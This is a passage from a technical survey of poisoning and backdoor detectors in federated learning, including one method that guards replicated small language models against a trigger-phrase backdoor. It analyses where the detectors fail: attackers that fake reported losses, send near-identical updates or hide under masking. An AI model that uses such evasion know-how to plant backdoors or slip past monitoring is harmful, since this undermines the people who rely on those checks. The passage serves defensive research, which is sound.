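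If the server leaves flagged losses out of the moving average and variance, the threshold stays at 2.142 and every later round sets off an alarm. These alarms are correct if the model is damaged, but the loss may have risen for a harmless reason, such as a harder held-out set or a new group of clients whose data pull the model in a different direction. If the server also restores the previous model after each alarm, training stops, because every new round repeats the change and fails the test.

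EDiT leaves flagged norms out of the mean and standard deviation it keeps for each worker. Under its formulas, a worker whose norms rise permanently above the limit would be excluded at every later synchronisation, because these statistics would stop changing. Kumar and colleagues argue that including a spike makes the detector less sensitive, while leaving it out biases the statistics downwards until the clipping becomes too aggressive. Their method, ZClip, therefore records the clipped norm instead of the original.

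This compromise handles moderate changes but not large ones. If the norm rises permanently by ten standard deviations, ZClip records a value only 0.625 standard deviations above the mean. Because that is less than the usual variation, the estimated variance falls by about 2% per step. The gap between the norm and the mean then grows in standard deviations, and the clipping never ends. Ignoring noise, this happens at the default settings when the rise exceeds about seven standard deviations. At the highest learning rate that Kumar and colleagues tried, the norms stayed high, ZClip clipped continuously, and the model diverged, as it also did with a fixed limit.

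Lucas and Saccucci offer a rule that separates isolated spikes from lasting changes. A single value beyond an outer limit, often four standard deviations from the target, is left out of the average and raises no alarm, but a second one immediately afterwards does. On a federated server, this rule would ignore any spike that lasts one round, whether it is benign or an attack, and would delay all other alarms by a round. Lucas and Saccucci recommend the rule only where outliers are known to occur, because outliers are a sign that something is wrong.

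None of these rules can determine whether a lasting rise in loss is acceptable, so the operator has to investigate and then either restore a model saved before the rise or accept the new level and restart the baseline from there. Restarting requires another warm-up, during which the server has no working threshold.

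## Tests of detectors that follow loss or accuracy over time

Only one of the five detectors in this section uses a standard deviation, which it calculates across one client's examples instead of across rounds. The others use a mean of recent scores, a schedule tied to the round number, a mean absolute deviation or a fixed limit on relative change. None uses the moving average and variance described above. The detectors also differ in who measures the loss or accuracy, which determines what a dishonest participant can hide.

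### BaFFLe: clients vote on the new model

A backdoor barely changes a model's overall accuracy, but it may change the mistakes the model makes on one or two classes. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, built a detector on this idea. In each round, the server asks ten randomly chosen clients to test the new global model on their own data:

1. The server sends these clients the new model and the last ℓ + 1 accepted models.
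2. For every class, each client measures how often a model mislabels examples of that class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it.
3. The client records how much each error rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, each new model becomes a point with 20 coordinates.
4. The client computes the newest point's local outlier factor, which compares the point's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours.
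5. The client votes to reject the model if this factor is above the mean factor of the last ℓ/4 accepted updates.
6. If at least q clients vote to reject, the server discards the new model and goes back to the previous one.

A factor near 1 means the point is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs. If the newest point typically lies 0.06 from its neighbours and they lie 0.02 from theirs, its factor is about 3.

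The threshold adapts to each client's data, but it has no variance term or multiplier. With ℓ = 20, it is the mean of five recent factors. If the factors were independent and symmetrically distributed, an honest update would exceed that mean about half the time. When the server ran the test alone on its own CIFAR-10 images, it usually flagged only 11% to 19% of honest updates, perhaps because a few large factors pull the mean up.

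The vote removes most of these false alarms. If ten clients each raised a false alarm independently in 15% of rounds, five or more would do so in the same round only 1% of the time. Real clients all evaluate the same model, so their false alarms probably coincide more often.

Andreina and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with α = 0.9, and ten clients trained in each round. After 10,000 clean rounds of training, a single attacker tried to replace the model with one that labelled cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. The table gives the results with a quorum of q = 5. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

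| Window ℓ | False alarm rate, client votes | False alarm rate, server alone | Missed detection rate, client votes | Missed detection rate, server alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 16–19% | 0–10% | 0% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 11–19% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 2–17% | 20–60% | 0–40% |

The window length strongly affects detection. Andreina and colleagues suggest that a long window contains many small outliers, which make a new one look less unusual. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, the detector missed every attack with a window of 10 and none with a window of 20. They chose 20 based on these results, so their main finding, 100% detection with false alarms below 5%, applies to a window tuned on the same tests. Each setting also had only five runs with at most three attacks each, and even catching 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

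A model that has trained for 10,000 rounds changes little from round to round, so attacks are easier to see. In a second test, Andreina and colleagues trained from scratch and turned the detector on at round 530. The detector missed one attack, on FEMNIST. They don't report a false alarm rate for that test, but they warn that honest updates early in training can change the class errors enough for the clients to reject them.

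They also tried an attacker that knew the method and sent only updates that passed the test on its own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three data splits, but the server and clients voting together missed none. The attacker couldn't check its update against data it had never seen. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) objects that a careful attacker can still make a malicious model perform like an honest one on validation data.

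Malicious clients can also lie when they vote. Andreina and colleagues estimate that the method can tolerate three liars among ten voters, assuming that half the honest voters judge correctly. At the default quorum of five, however, if three liars approve a poisoned model, five of the seven honest voters must reject it to block it. If only half of them notice the backdoor, the model passes. If the three liars vote to reject a clean model, two mistaken votes from honest voters are enough to block it. With a 15% false alarm rate per honest voter, that would happen in about 28% of rounds, compared with 1% if all ten voters were honest.

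### Average accuracy deviation detection

A server with its own labelled data can test each client's model directly. Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022), in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, compared each model's accuracy on 10,000 test images with the average accuracy of all the clients' models in that round. The server flags a client if its accuracy is below the average by more than

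$$\frac{1.6\,(3300\ln x)^{1/3}}{x^{2/3}} \ \text{percentage points}, \qquad x = \text{round number} + 2,$$

counting rounds from zero. The allowance shrinks from about 13 points in the first round to about 5 in the sixteenth. The average adapts to the clients' results, but the allowance depends only on the round number. Valadi, Englund and colleagues fitted its curve to the variation they had seen among clients in training, so it would need refitting for a task that learns faster or slower.

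A second version also compares accuracies class by class, with an allowance 4.8 times as large. They tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of them malicious, over 16 rounds. The clients submitted 32 malicious models and 128 honest ones in total:

| Attack | Accuracy compared | Malicious models flagged | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels on up to 36% of images | Overall | 16 of 32 | 3 of 128 |
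| One class relabelled as another | Overall | 14 of 32 | 1 of 128 |
| One class relabelled at random | Overall | 6 of 32 | 3 of 128 |
| One class relabelled at random | Overall and by class | 22 of 32 | 3 of 128 |
| Returning the server's model untrained | Overall and by class | 6 of 32 | 3 of 128 |

The false alarm rate was at most 2.3%, but the detector usually missed at least half of the malicious models. Valadi, Englund and colleagues deliberately used weak attacks, aiming to lower the final accuracy by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points, so the results show how the detector handles borderline cases. Checking each class separately helped most when the attack changed only one class, because the damage is then ten times as concentrated.

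The last row describes clients that skip training and so always pass a test of update norms. An accuracy test can catch them early in training, when a round still improves a model noticeably. In a separate run, the server permanently disconnected any client flagged three times in ten rounds, which removed both of the clients that skipped training after the third round. Final accuracy fell by 1.14 points, compared with 1.01 when they stayed, so removing them brought no benefit, because the model went without their data either way.

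Every client in these tests had the same mixture of classes. Valadi, Englund and colleagues say the method's two likely weak points are heterogeneous data and the threshold function. The class-by-class version assumes that every client has examples of every class, so a client without pictures of horses could fail the test on horses. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, replacing the schedule with a rule that computes the mean and standard deviation from the clients closest to the average and flags any client too many standard deviations away.

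### FedVal: a weight instead of a cut-off

A year later, Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, replaced the threshold with a weight that falls gradually as a client's loss rises. The server measures the loss $L_{k,d}$ of client $d$'s model on validation examples of class $k$ and computes the score

$$S_d = \sum_k \left[\max\!\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L}\right)^{s}\right)\frac{3\,(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{A_k} + 9\right].$$

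Here $\bar L_k$ is the clients' average loss on class $k$, $\bar L$ is the average over all classes, and $A_k$ is the mean absolute deviation of the losses. The implementation adds a similar term for the overall loss. Each client's score then becomes its weight in the average.

A client with average losses gets 9 points per class. If the classes are equally hard, a client that is three mean absolute deviations worse on all of them gets zero, so the three works much like a multiplier on the deviation. The factor containing $s$ makes differences count more on classes where the clients do badly. A client that does well on a class most others lack can therefore get a high weight, whereas a distance test would probably treat it as an outlier.

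Unlike the median absolute deviation (MAD), the mean absolute deviation offers little protection against masking. If the server computes it across a round's clients, m attackers with equal losses among n clients can't lie more than n/(2m) deviations above the mean. For two attackers among ten clients, that limit is 2.5, so their weights never reach zero if the classes are equally hard. Four attackers among ten would keep about 23% of the total weight, compared with 40% in a plain average.

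Yet training converged even with 80% of the clients malicious, probably because the server also adjusts $s$. In every round it tries five values and keeps the one whose model has the lowest validation loss. A larger $s$ steepens the penalty on the classes that the attackers damage most. If so, the protection comes largely from testing the combined model on clean data, which works even when honest clients are a minority.

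Valadi, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that one colluding client could shift the mean to hide the others. They consider this mostly irrelevant for classification, where they say losses have an inherent limit. But cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit unless the software imposes one, so the concern applies to classifiers too.

The *FedVal* experiments included heterogeneous data. In one, 70% of the clients lacked two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Most other methods had near-zero accuracy on those two classes, while *FedVal* learned them. On FEMNIST, it raised accuracy on lowercase letters, which are rare in that dataset, from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. The server needed only one validation example per class to defend against attacks on overall accuracy, and about 7.5 per class against a backdoor that labelled horses as deer. *FedVal* never flags clients, so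 it has no false alarm rate to compare with those of the other detectors.

### FL-LTD: losses that clients report

A server without labelled data could ask the clients for their losses. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, the method FL-LTD has each client report its average training loss $\ell_t$ with its update. The server computes the relative change from that client's previous report:

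$$\Delta_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}|}{\ell_{t-1} + \epsilon},$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The server flags the client if the change is above an upper threshold, which may indicate poisoning. It also flags a client whose loss has hardly changed but is still high, which may indicate that the client isn't training. A minimum loss for this second test keeps it from flagging clients that have finished learning.

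The server keeps a flagged client in the average at a reduced weight. A counter starts at a fixed value M and falls by one in each round without a new flag, and the client regains its full weight when the counter reaches zero. An attacker that alternates between good and bad rounds therefore can't recover its influence immediately.

The test measures each client's loss against its own loss from the previous round, so the reference adapts every round. Both thresholds are fixed, however, and the paper leaves adaptive ones to future work. Dividing by the previous loss also doesn't account for the stage of training. The test treats a fall in loss like a rise, so an honest client whose loss falls from 2.0 to 0.8 early in training registers a 60% change. A single odd round can cause two flags. If the loss goes from 0.5 to 2.0 and back, the relative changes are 300% and 75%.

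In the FL-LTD experiment, five clients, one of them malicious, trained on heterogeneous MNIST data for 20 rounds. Final accuracy was 0.84 with FL-LTD and 0.41 with plain averaging under the same attack. The paper does not report how often the server flagged the malicious client or how often it flagged the other four, and the experiment covered only one dataset and one type of attack.

The attack also doesn't fully explain why plain averaging's accuracy fell to 0.41. The paper describes a client that alters its reported loss while still taking part in training, but plain averaging ignores reported losses. The client must also have sent harmful updates, or something else in the set-up must have differed.

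An attacker that sends harmful updates has no reason to report an erratic loss. It could report a loss 5% lower each round, or copy the losses from an honest training run, and pass both tests whatever updates it sends. The result of 0.84 therefore applies only to attackers that report an erratic loss. Reported losses are more useful for detecting faults, because a client with corrupted data or a broken training script will usually report its real loss.

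### Clients that check the server

A malicious server is a different threat. In an active gradient inversion attack, the server sends a client a manipulated model designed so that the client's update reveals its private training examples. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, developed tests that a client can run before it trains. One of them compares the loss on each of the client's examples under the new model with the loss under the model the client kept from its last round. At the standard settings, it flags the new model if at least two of these conditions hold:

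- The largest loss is above 10 and more than ten times the previous largest.
- More than 10% of the examples have a loss above the previous mean plus three standard deviations.
- The 95th percentile of the losses has more than tripled.
- The standard deviation divided by the mean has grown by more than half.

The second condition is the mean-plus-kσ rule at k = 3, applied to one client's examples. Its limit of 10% equals the bound from Cantelli's inequality, so a model that leaves the distribution of losses unchanged cannot exceed it. The mean and standard deviation come from the previous model, so a manipulated model cannot inflate them. The remaining cut-offs are fixed.

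Carletti and colleagues also test the model's weights for artificial patterns and its gradients for an unusual drop in size. With all three tests running on heterogeneous data (α = 0.3), clients detected every attack in all 22 combinations of attack, dataset and number of clients. False alarm rates were usually below 1%, but reached 33.9% and 24.3% in two settings with ten clients. At the higher rate, a client would refuse to train in about 68 of 200 honest rounds.

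Carletti and colleagues attribute these false alarms mainly to the loss test. One likely cause is that the test compares the average with the client's own model, which has just trained on the client's data and will often fit those data better than an honest average does. The targeted clients also had small datasets, and with 64 examples the 95th percentile depends on the three or four largest losses. Heterogeneity can't be the whole explanation, because one ten-client setting had no false alarms with heterogeneous data but a false-alarm rate of 22.8% when every client's data came from the same distribution.

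Looser thresholds reduced the two high false-alarm rates to 4.1% and 3.7%, with detection still close to 100%. But the attack in both settings uses a formula to set the weights of whole layers, which the weight test can detect without using the loss. The loss test may therefore have added false alarms in these settings without detecting any more attacks.

When clients miss rounds, the model available for comparison is older. If 30% of clients take part in each round, a client waits about 3.3 rounds on average between turns, and an honest model may change a lot in that time. Carletti and colleagues tested partial participation with two attacks on one dataset and found AUCs between 0.989 and 0.999. They give no false alarm rates for this test, and a high AUC doesn't rule out frequent false alarms, since the setting with the 33.9% false alarm rate had an AUC of 0.974. They also did not test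 partial participation in the two settings with the highest false alarm rates.

### Server-held data, client votes and reported losses

A malicious client can't alter a test that the server runs on its own data, but it can design its update to pass. The main difficulty is getting data that resemble the clients'. On FEMNIST, with a window of 20, the false alarm rate of BaFFLe's server-only version rose from zero to 18% as the server's share of the data shrank from 1% to 0.1% or less. *FedVal* worked with far fewer examples, but its validation set contained every class, including those that most clients lacked. *FedVal* and the accuracy test also require access to each client's model, which secure aggregation prevents.

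Client voting works with secure aggregation because voters evaluate only the combined model. It also draws on data that neither the server nor the attacker has seen, and a dishonest voter controls only one vote in ten. However, with a window of 20, each voter must download about 200 megabytes of past models, or about 20 megabytes with compression. An alarm also doesn't identify the attacker.

Reported losses require only one number per client and show which client is concerned, but each client controls the number it reports. Schemes that weight clients by reported accuracy have the same weakness. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) considers drones that learn to recognise fake GPS signals, with a coordinator that weights each drone's model by the accuracy the drone reports. If nine honest drones report 50% and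 a malicious one claims 100%, its weight rises from 10% to 18%. The paper's proposed defence relies on a small clean dataset that the coordinator collects itself and never shares with the drones.

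## Comparing several models trained in parallel

Every defence so far protects a single global model. Behfar and Mortier train several replicas of a small language model in parallel, each on its own random sample of clients, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of poisoning. Their method, Multi-Model Rotation, uses both kinds of adaptive threshold, one for the distances between replicas and one for each replica's loss on held-out data.

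### Multi-Model Rotation

All replicas start from the same parameters. The server then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a new random sample of clients for each replica. The samples may overlap.
2. Send each replica to its clients and average their updates into that replica only.
3. At regular intervals, save a checkpoint, which is a consensus of all the replicas.
4. Also at regular intervals, measure the distance between every pair of replicas and each replica's held-out loss.
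5. Flag any pair whose distance exceeds the mean plus k standard deviations of that round's distances. Flag any replica whose loss jumps too far above its own moving average.
6. After a flag, identify the suspected clients and respond.

For replicas with parameters $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$, the distance is

$$D_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \theta_i - \theta_j \rVert^2}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \theta_i \rVert^2 + \lVert \theta_j \rVert^2\right)}.$$

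The server divides the distance between two replicas by their average squared length so that the result doesn't depend on the overall scale of the parameters. It also computes how much the two replicas' losses differ, on average, on the same held-out examples. Each replica's overall divergence score is a weighted sum of these two measures, averaged over the other replicas.

Behfar and Mortier say their thresholds don't rely on fixed hyperparameters, but someone has to choose k and the length of the moving average. They don't give a value for either in the main text or the appendices, and they don't report a false alarm rate.

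### From a flagged replica to its clients

A large distance between two replicas means at least one of them received unusual updates from its clients. The server then has to find the malicious clients among many honest ones. If five of a flagged replica's 20 clients that round were malicious, isolating all 20 would give a precision of only 25%.

Behfar and Mortier propose using the overlap between samples to narrow the list. A malicious client should appear in flagged replicas more often than an honest one, but the server can notice this only if it keeps a record for each client. Their algorithm starts with an empty set of client histories, although they present doing without such histories as an advantage over earlier detectors. Their theorem on clients that rarely take part therefore also applies to this step. The algorithm also uses the clients' individual updates to identify suspects,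 but it doesn't specify how. Secure aggregation would hide those updates, though the server could still measure the replicas' distances and losses.

The server can respond by isolating suspect replicas, reducing their weight or rolling back to a checkpoint. However, the algorithm saves each round's checkpoint before it runs detection, so the checkpoint can include a poisoned replica. If the consensus is a plain average of three replicas, the checkpoint keeps a third of the poisoned replica's deviation. Saving each checkpoint after detection, and only when nothing is flagged, would reduce this risk. Restoring a single replica also leaves it some rounds behind the others, which could set off another alarm.

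### The theorem on distances between replicas

Behfar and Mortier support the method with a theorem about two replicas that start a round with the same parameters. Each replica averages the updates of n randomly chosen clients, and the expected squared distance between them after the round is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta^1-\theta^2\rVert^2 = \frac{2\eta^2}{n}\Big(p(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2 + p\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_m) + (1-p)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h)\Big).$$

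- η is the step size by which the server multiplies the average update.
- p is the share of clients that are malicious.
- b is the bias, a fixed vector that every malicious client adds to its update.
- $\Sigma_h$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the covariance matrices of the random variation in honest and malicious updates. The trace, tr, adds up the variances of all the coordinates, so it measures the total noise in an update.

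Suppose honest and malicious updates are equally noisy, 10% of clients are malicious, and the squared length of the bias equals the total noise variance. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the noise variance, and the other two terms add up to the noise variance. Poisoning therefore raises the expected squared distance by 9% and the distance by about 4.4%.

The introduction to the paper says that poisoning necessarily increases the expected divergence, but the appendix gives a condition. The divergence rises only if

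$$(1-p)\lVert b\rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_m) - \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_h) > 0.$$

Coordinated attackers can break this condition by sending nearly identical updates. If the malicious updates in the example have no noise, the expected squared distance falls by 1%, because they replace a tenth of the noisy updates.

The bias raises the squared distance by 9% whatever the sample size, because the increase and the squared distance between unpoisoned replicas are both proportional to 1/n. Behfar and Mortier conclude that smaller samples make detection easier, but they base this on the absolute increase. Differences between honest clients do affect the percentage, because the theorem treats them as noise. If they make the noise variance four times as large for everyone, the same bias raises the squared distance by only 2.25%.

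### Poison that reaches every replica

The theorem predicts that poisoning raises the distances between replicas above what they would otherwise be, but the server compares each distance with the others in the same round. If attackers are spread evenly over the replicas, they raise all the distances together. When every distance grows by 4.4%, the mean, standard deviation and threshold do too, so the server flags the same pairs it would have flagged without the attack.

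To detect the predicted rise, the server would have to compare the round's average distance with that of earlier rounds. A 9% rise could be noticeable in a large model. If the noise is normal and spread evenly over 10,000 independent directions, the squared distance varies by only about 1.4% from its expected value. But changes in the learning rate or the mix of clients also alter the distances, and an attack that began in the first round would already be part of the baseline.

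Even that comparison would miss most of the damage. The malicious clients shift the expected average update by pb in every replica, and this shift cancels when the server subtracts one replica from another. The subtraction leaves only the chance variation in how many attackers each sample contains. With p = 0.1 and 20 clients per replica, the attack moves each replica by 0.1ηb per round on average, and sampling makes two replicas differ by about 0.095ηb. If the updates simply add up, after 20 rounds the shared shift has grown to 2ηb and the difference to only about 0.42ηb.

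*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) also trains many models on subsets of clients, but each model keeps the same subset throughout training. The models vote on every prediction, and the server doesn't try to detect malicious clients. With five malicious clients among 100 and subsets of ten, about 58% of the possible subsets contain no malicious clients, so most models never receive a poisoned update. In Multi-Model Rotation, a replica that receives no malicious updates in one round will probably receive some in a later one.

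The loss test can detect poison that reaches all replicas equally, because it compares each replica's current loss with its past loss. But a backdoor may barely change the loss on ordinary prompts, so both tests could miss it if the attackers are spread evenly across the replicas.

### Three replicas give only three distances

The distance test can react when one replica happens to receive many more attackers than the others. Behfar and Mortier use three replicas, A, B and C, in their main experiment, which give only three distances (A–B, A–C and B–C). If C deviates, both A–C and B–C rise. Because of the ceiling on a group of high scores, two of the three distances can't both be more than 0.58 sample standard deviations above the mean.

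Suppose models A and B are 1.0 apart and model C is 3.0 from each. The mean distance is 2.33 and the standard deviation is 1.15. If the threshold is the mean plus k standard deviations, then at k = 1 it is 3.49 and the server flags nothing. In a clean round with pairwise distances of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.10, the threshold is 1.09, and the server flags the pair at 1.10.

A low multiplier k doesn't solve this. The largest of three unequal distances is always at least 0.577 standard deviations above their mean, so any k below 0.577 raises an alarm in every round. The table gives the false alarm rate for other values of k, assuming that the three distances in a clean round are normally distributed with equal variances and equal pairwise correlations.

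| k | How many of C's two distances the server can flag | Clean rounds with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both | 100% |
| 0.8 | At most one | 77% |
| 1.0 | At most one | 50% |
| 1.1 | At most one | 30% |
| 1.2 or more | None | 0% |

For multipliers between 0.58 and 1.15, a larger deviation is harder to detect. As C moves away from A and B, the difference between its distances to them becomes small relative to the distances themselves, and each distance approaches 0.577 standard deviations above the mean. The server is then less likely to raise an alarm than in a clean round. When it does flag a pair, such as B–C, the flag alone doesn't show which of the two deviated.

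Testing each replica's overall divergence score would work better. In the example, the average distance to the other two replicas is 3.0 for C and 2.0 for A and B, which puts C 1.15 standard deviations above the mean. At k = 1, the server would flag only C. But under the same assumptions, the false alarm rates would stay the same because the server would still be comparing only three numbers.

Adding replicas only slowly raises the limit on how far above the mean all of one replica's distances can be. Five replicas give ten pairwise distances, four of which involve any given replica, and those four can't all be more than 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. To flag every distance of one deviating replica, the server needs at least 11 replicas for a threshold of k = 2 standard deviations and 21 for k = 3. If a fixed number of clients were divided among that many replicas without overlap,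 each replica would learn from very few updates per round.

### The experiment

Behfar and Mortier simulated 100 clients on one workstation for 20 rounds, with three replicas. In separate runs, each client took part in a round with a probability of 20%, 50% or 100%. The clients trained a small language model on random selections from a short list of sentence openings, such as "Once upon a time" and "To bake a cake, first". To plant a backdoor, attackers added trigger phrases such as "Press the red button to".

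They argue that such simple text is enough because the detectors depend on the geometry of the updates, not their meaning. But the data determine that geometry. Clients that share a few sentence openings probably differ much less than phone users do, and the theorem implies that small differences between honest clients make poisoning easier to detect.

The comparison used the backdoor attack and two other detectors, FLANDERS and one they call Robust. A server with no defence had an AUC of about 0.5, as expected. The other AUCs were approximately:

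| Clients taking part | Multi-Model Rotation | FLANDERS | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75–0.9 | Fell to 0.55 | Rose to 0.65–0.7 |
| 50% | Rose to 0.7–0.75 | 0.55–0.6 | Settled at 0.5–0.6 |

When all clients took part, the highest AUC was around 0.90. These results suggest that replicas carry useful information about an attack, but AUC evaluates only the scores, so it doesn't show how well either adaptive threshold works.

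It is also unclear which cases the AUC compares. If all 100 clients take part, 10 of them are malicious, and each replica gets a third of the clients, a replica has about a 99% chance of including at least one attacker. That would leave few clean replicas for comparison, unless the clean cases came from separate runs.

Results also varied by type of attack. When attackers enlarged their updates, the AUC peaked at about 0.8 in the early rounds and later settled at 0.5 to 0.6. For backdoors, it reached 0.65 to 0.7 in this comparison. For slow drift, in which attackers add a small bias every round, it was usually 0.3 to 0.45. An AUC below 0.5 means the attacked cases tended to get lower scores than the clean ones. According to the theorem, this could happen when attackers' updates vary less than those of honest clients, but the experiment didn't measure that variation.

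Unlike the AUC, detection delay depends on the thresholds. Multi-Model Rotation had a delay close to zero at all three participation rates, while FLANDERS typically took one to three rounds when 20% of clients took part, and Robust took longer. A short delay is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, because a detector that raises an alarm at random in half of all rounds has an average delay of only one round. The loss test can't explain detection in the first rounds, because it has no past losses to average yet.

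Multi-Model Rotation had the lowest measured running time per round, lower even than that of the server without a defence. Comparing replicas takes extra time, so the implementations must have differed in some other way.

### FLANDERS and the adapted baselines

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, designed FLANDERS on the assumption that honest clients' models are easier to predict than malicious ones. The server arranges the clients' models from one round as the columns of a matrix, $\Theta_{t-1}$, and forecasts the next round's matrix as

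$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B.$$

The matrix A captures relations between parameters, and B captures relations between clients. The server fits both to recent rounds, using a random sample of 500 parameters to limit the computation. A client's score is the distance between the forecast and the model it sends. The server keeps a fixed number of clients with the lowest scores and discards the rest. It also replaces the discarded clients' models in its records with earlier ones or with the global model, so that they don't distort the next forecast.

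Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLANDERS with 100 clients, all participating in each of 50 rounds. When 20% of the clients were malicious, it removed every malicious client and no honest ones in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and attack. In the other three, which all used the same attack, precision was 0.13, 0.13 and 0.58, compared with 0.20 for choosing clients at random. It made no mistakes when 80% were malicious.

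In all these results, precision equals the share of attackers caught, which can only happen if the server removes exactly as many clients as there are attackers. The number of clients to keep therefore appears to match the number of honest clients, which an operator wouldn't know. With that number fixed, FLANDERS would also discard honest clients in rounds without an attack.

The backdoor comparison is a poor fit for FLANDERS. Gabrielli and colleagues built it for untargeted attacks and left targeted ones to future work. They also say it suits federations of tens to hundreds of organisations better than large populations of devices. If a client was absent from the previous round, the server has no forecast for it and scores it by its distance from the global model. At a participation rate of 20%, the server scores about 80% of the clients in a round this way.

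Behfar and Mortier also changed the method. In their main description of the baseline, the server stores recent updates, computes a robust centre and scores the round by the distance from that centre to the farthest update. It flags the round if that distance exceeds a smoothed historical level by a fixed factor. This procedure doesn't include the original's forecasts, which come from a matrix autoregressive model, abbreviated MAR. Behfar and Mortier expand MAR as "Model-Activation Representation". Elsewhere they describe compressing each update to 128 numbers and filling a client's missing rounds with its latest update. The AUC of about 0.55 therefore applies to their adaptation and may not reflect how the original would perform.

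The Robust baseline, also their own combination, averages updates after trimming the extreme values of each parameter. Its score is the number of median absolute deviations between the largest update norm and the median norm. A backdoor update with an ordinary norm doesn't affect that score, whatever its direction.

### Changing the number of replicas

In a separate test with sparse attacks, Behfar and Mortier used one, two, three or five replicas. Five of the 100 clients were malicious and each client took part in 20% of rounds, so rounds had one attacker on average and about a third had none. They ran each of the three attacks with three random seeds, for a total of nine runs for each number of replicas.

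With a single model, the detector never became active. With two replicas, there is only one distance and so no standard deviation, but the server recorded some spikes in the variance of the held-out loss. With three replicas, the setting of the main experiment, the server quarantined replicas in one of the nine runs, during a slow-drift attack. With five replicas, unusual distances appeared in four of the nine runs.

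This is the most direct evidence on how the thresholds perform, and it is hard to reconcile with the near-zero delays in the main experiment. With three replicas, the only attack that led to a quarantine was also the one with the lowest AUC. The reported distances are also inconsistent with the formula for $D_{ij}$. Its maximum is 4, reached only when one replica's parameters are the exact negatives of the other's, but the reported values include 20.7 and 99.47, so the software must have measured something else.

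In the one run with a quarantine, the server removed two of the three replicas, possibly because it flagged a pair without identifying which replica had deviated. That left one replica with nothing to compare it to.

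## False alarms from unusual honest clients and the choice of multiplier

An honest client can score as high as an attacker if its data are rare. Suppose a round has 100 honest clients. Ninety have scores around 1.0, and the other ten, whose data are rare, have scores around 1.6. Within each group, scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The overall mean is 1.06. The overall variance is the within-group variance, 0.01, plus the between-group variance, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.0324. The standard deviation is therefore 0.206. The table shows how three rules affect the ten clients, and what the same result would mean if those ten were malicious.

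| Rule | Threshold | Share of the ten flagged | If honest: false alarm rate over all 100 clients | If malicious: missed detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean + 2 standard deviations | 1.47 | 90% | 9.0% | 10% |
| Mean + 3 standard deviations | 1.68 | 22% | 2.2% | 78% |
| Median + 3 scaled MADs | 1.36 | 99% | 9.9% | 1% |

The scores are the same whether the ten clients are honest or malicious, so no rule that uses only these scores can tell the two cases apart. In both cases, *TinyGuard*'s cut-off would reject the ten clients and *FL-CLEANER*'s gap rule would usually accept them.

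Each of the three rules in the table flags at most about one in 5,000 scores from the other ninety clients, so nearly all the false alarms fall on the clients with rare data. The overall rates are also far higher than the 2.3% at k = 2 and 0.135% at k = 3 that the normal curve predicts.

The mean + 3 standard deviations rule is the most lenient toward the ten unusual honest clients because of masking. Using the median and the MAD instead largely removes masking, which makes attackers easier to catch but also causes more false alarms for unusual honest clients.

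Masking protects only groups that are large enough, so the server is more likely to exclude clients with rarer data. If just two of the 100 clients had rare data, a threshold of mean + 3 standard deviations would flag each of them about 98% of the time. If twenty did, it would flag each about 0.1% of the time.

### Measured scores and local training

In real training, the attacker may not be the outlier. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) recorded the size of every client's updates on CIFAR-10, divided among 100 clients with α = 0.3. Ten random clients trained in each round, and one of the 100 was planting a backdoor. The attacker's updates were slightly smaller on average than those of most honest clients. It also had an ordinary amount of data and an ordinary class imbalance, while some honest clients had both a lot of data and very uneven classes.

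They then compared each client's average update norm with how often the server misclassified that client. The server more often misclassified clients with larger and more variable norms. One attacker on one dataset is weak evidence about backdoors in general, but the results for honest clients show that the pattern in the example above also occurs in actual training.

If an attacker's norm is below the round's mean, it is also below any threshold set at the mean plus a positive multiple k of the standard deviation. The rule therefore misses the attacker, and any client it flags is honest. Raising k reduces these false alarms but doesn't help detect the attacker, so the operator needs a different score.

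The amount of local training also affects how well a score separates malicious clients from honest ones. Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) argued in *SparseFed* that honest updates move further apart as clients make more passes over their data, so a malicious update no longer stands out by its distance from the rest. They used a single pass in their own tests to give outlier-removal rules the best chance.

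An adaptive threshold rises when honest scores spread out, which keeps the false alarm rate steady but lets the server miss more attackers. Suppose malicious scores average four honest standard deviations above the honest mean, and the server knows the honest mean and standard deviation. At k = 2, it misses 2.3% of attackers. If extra local training doubles the honest spread and leaves the malicious scores unchanged, they average only two standard deviations above the mean, and the server misses half of the attackers while the false alarm rate stays at 2.3%.

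When all honest clients become more varied, the threshold rises and attackers pass. The threshold stays low if only a small group of honest clients differs from the rest, so that group is flagged.

### The lower bound for heterogeneous data

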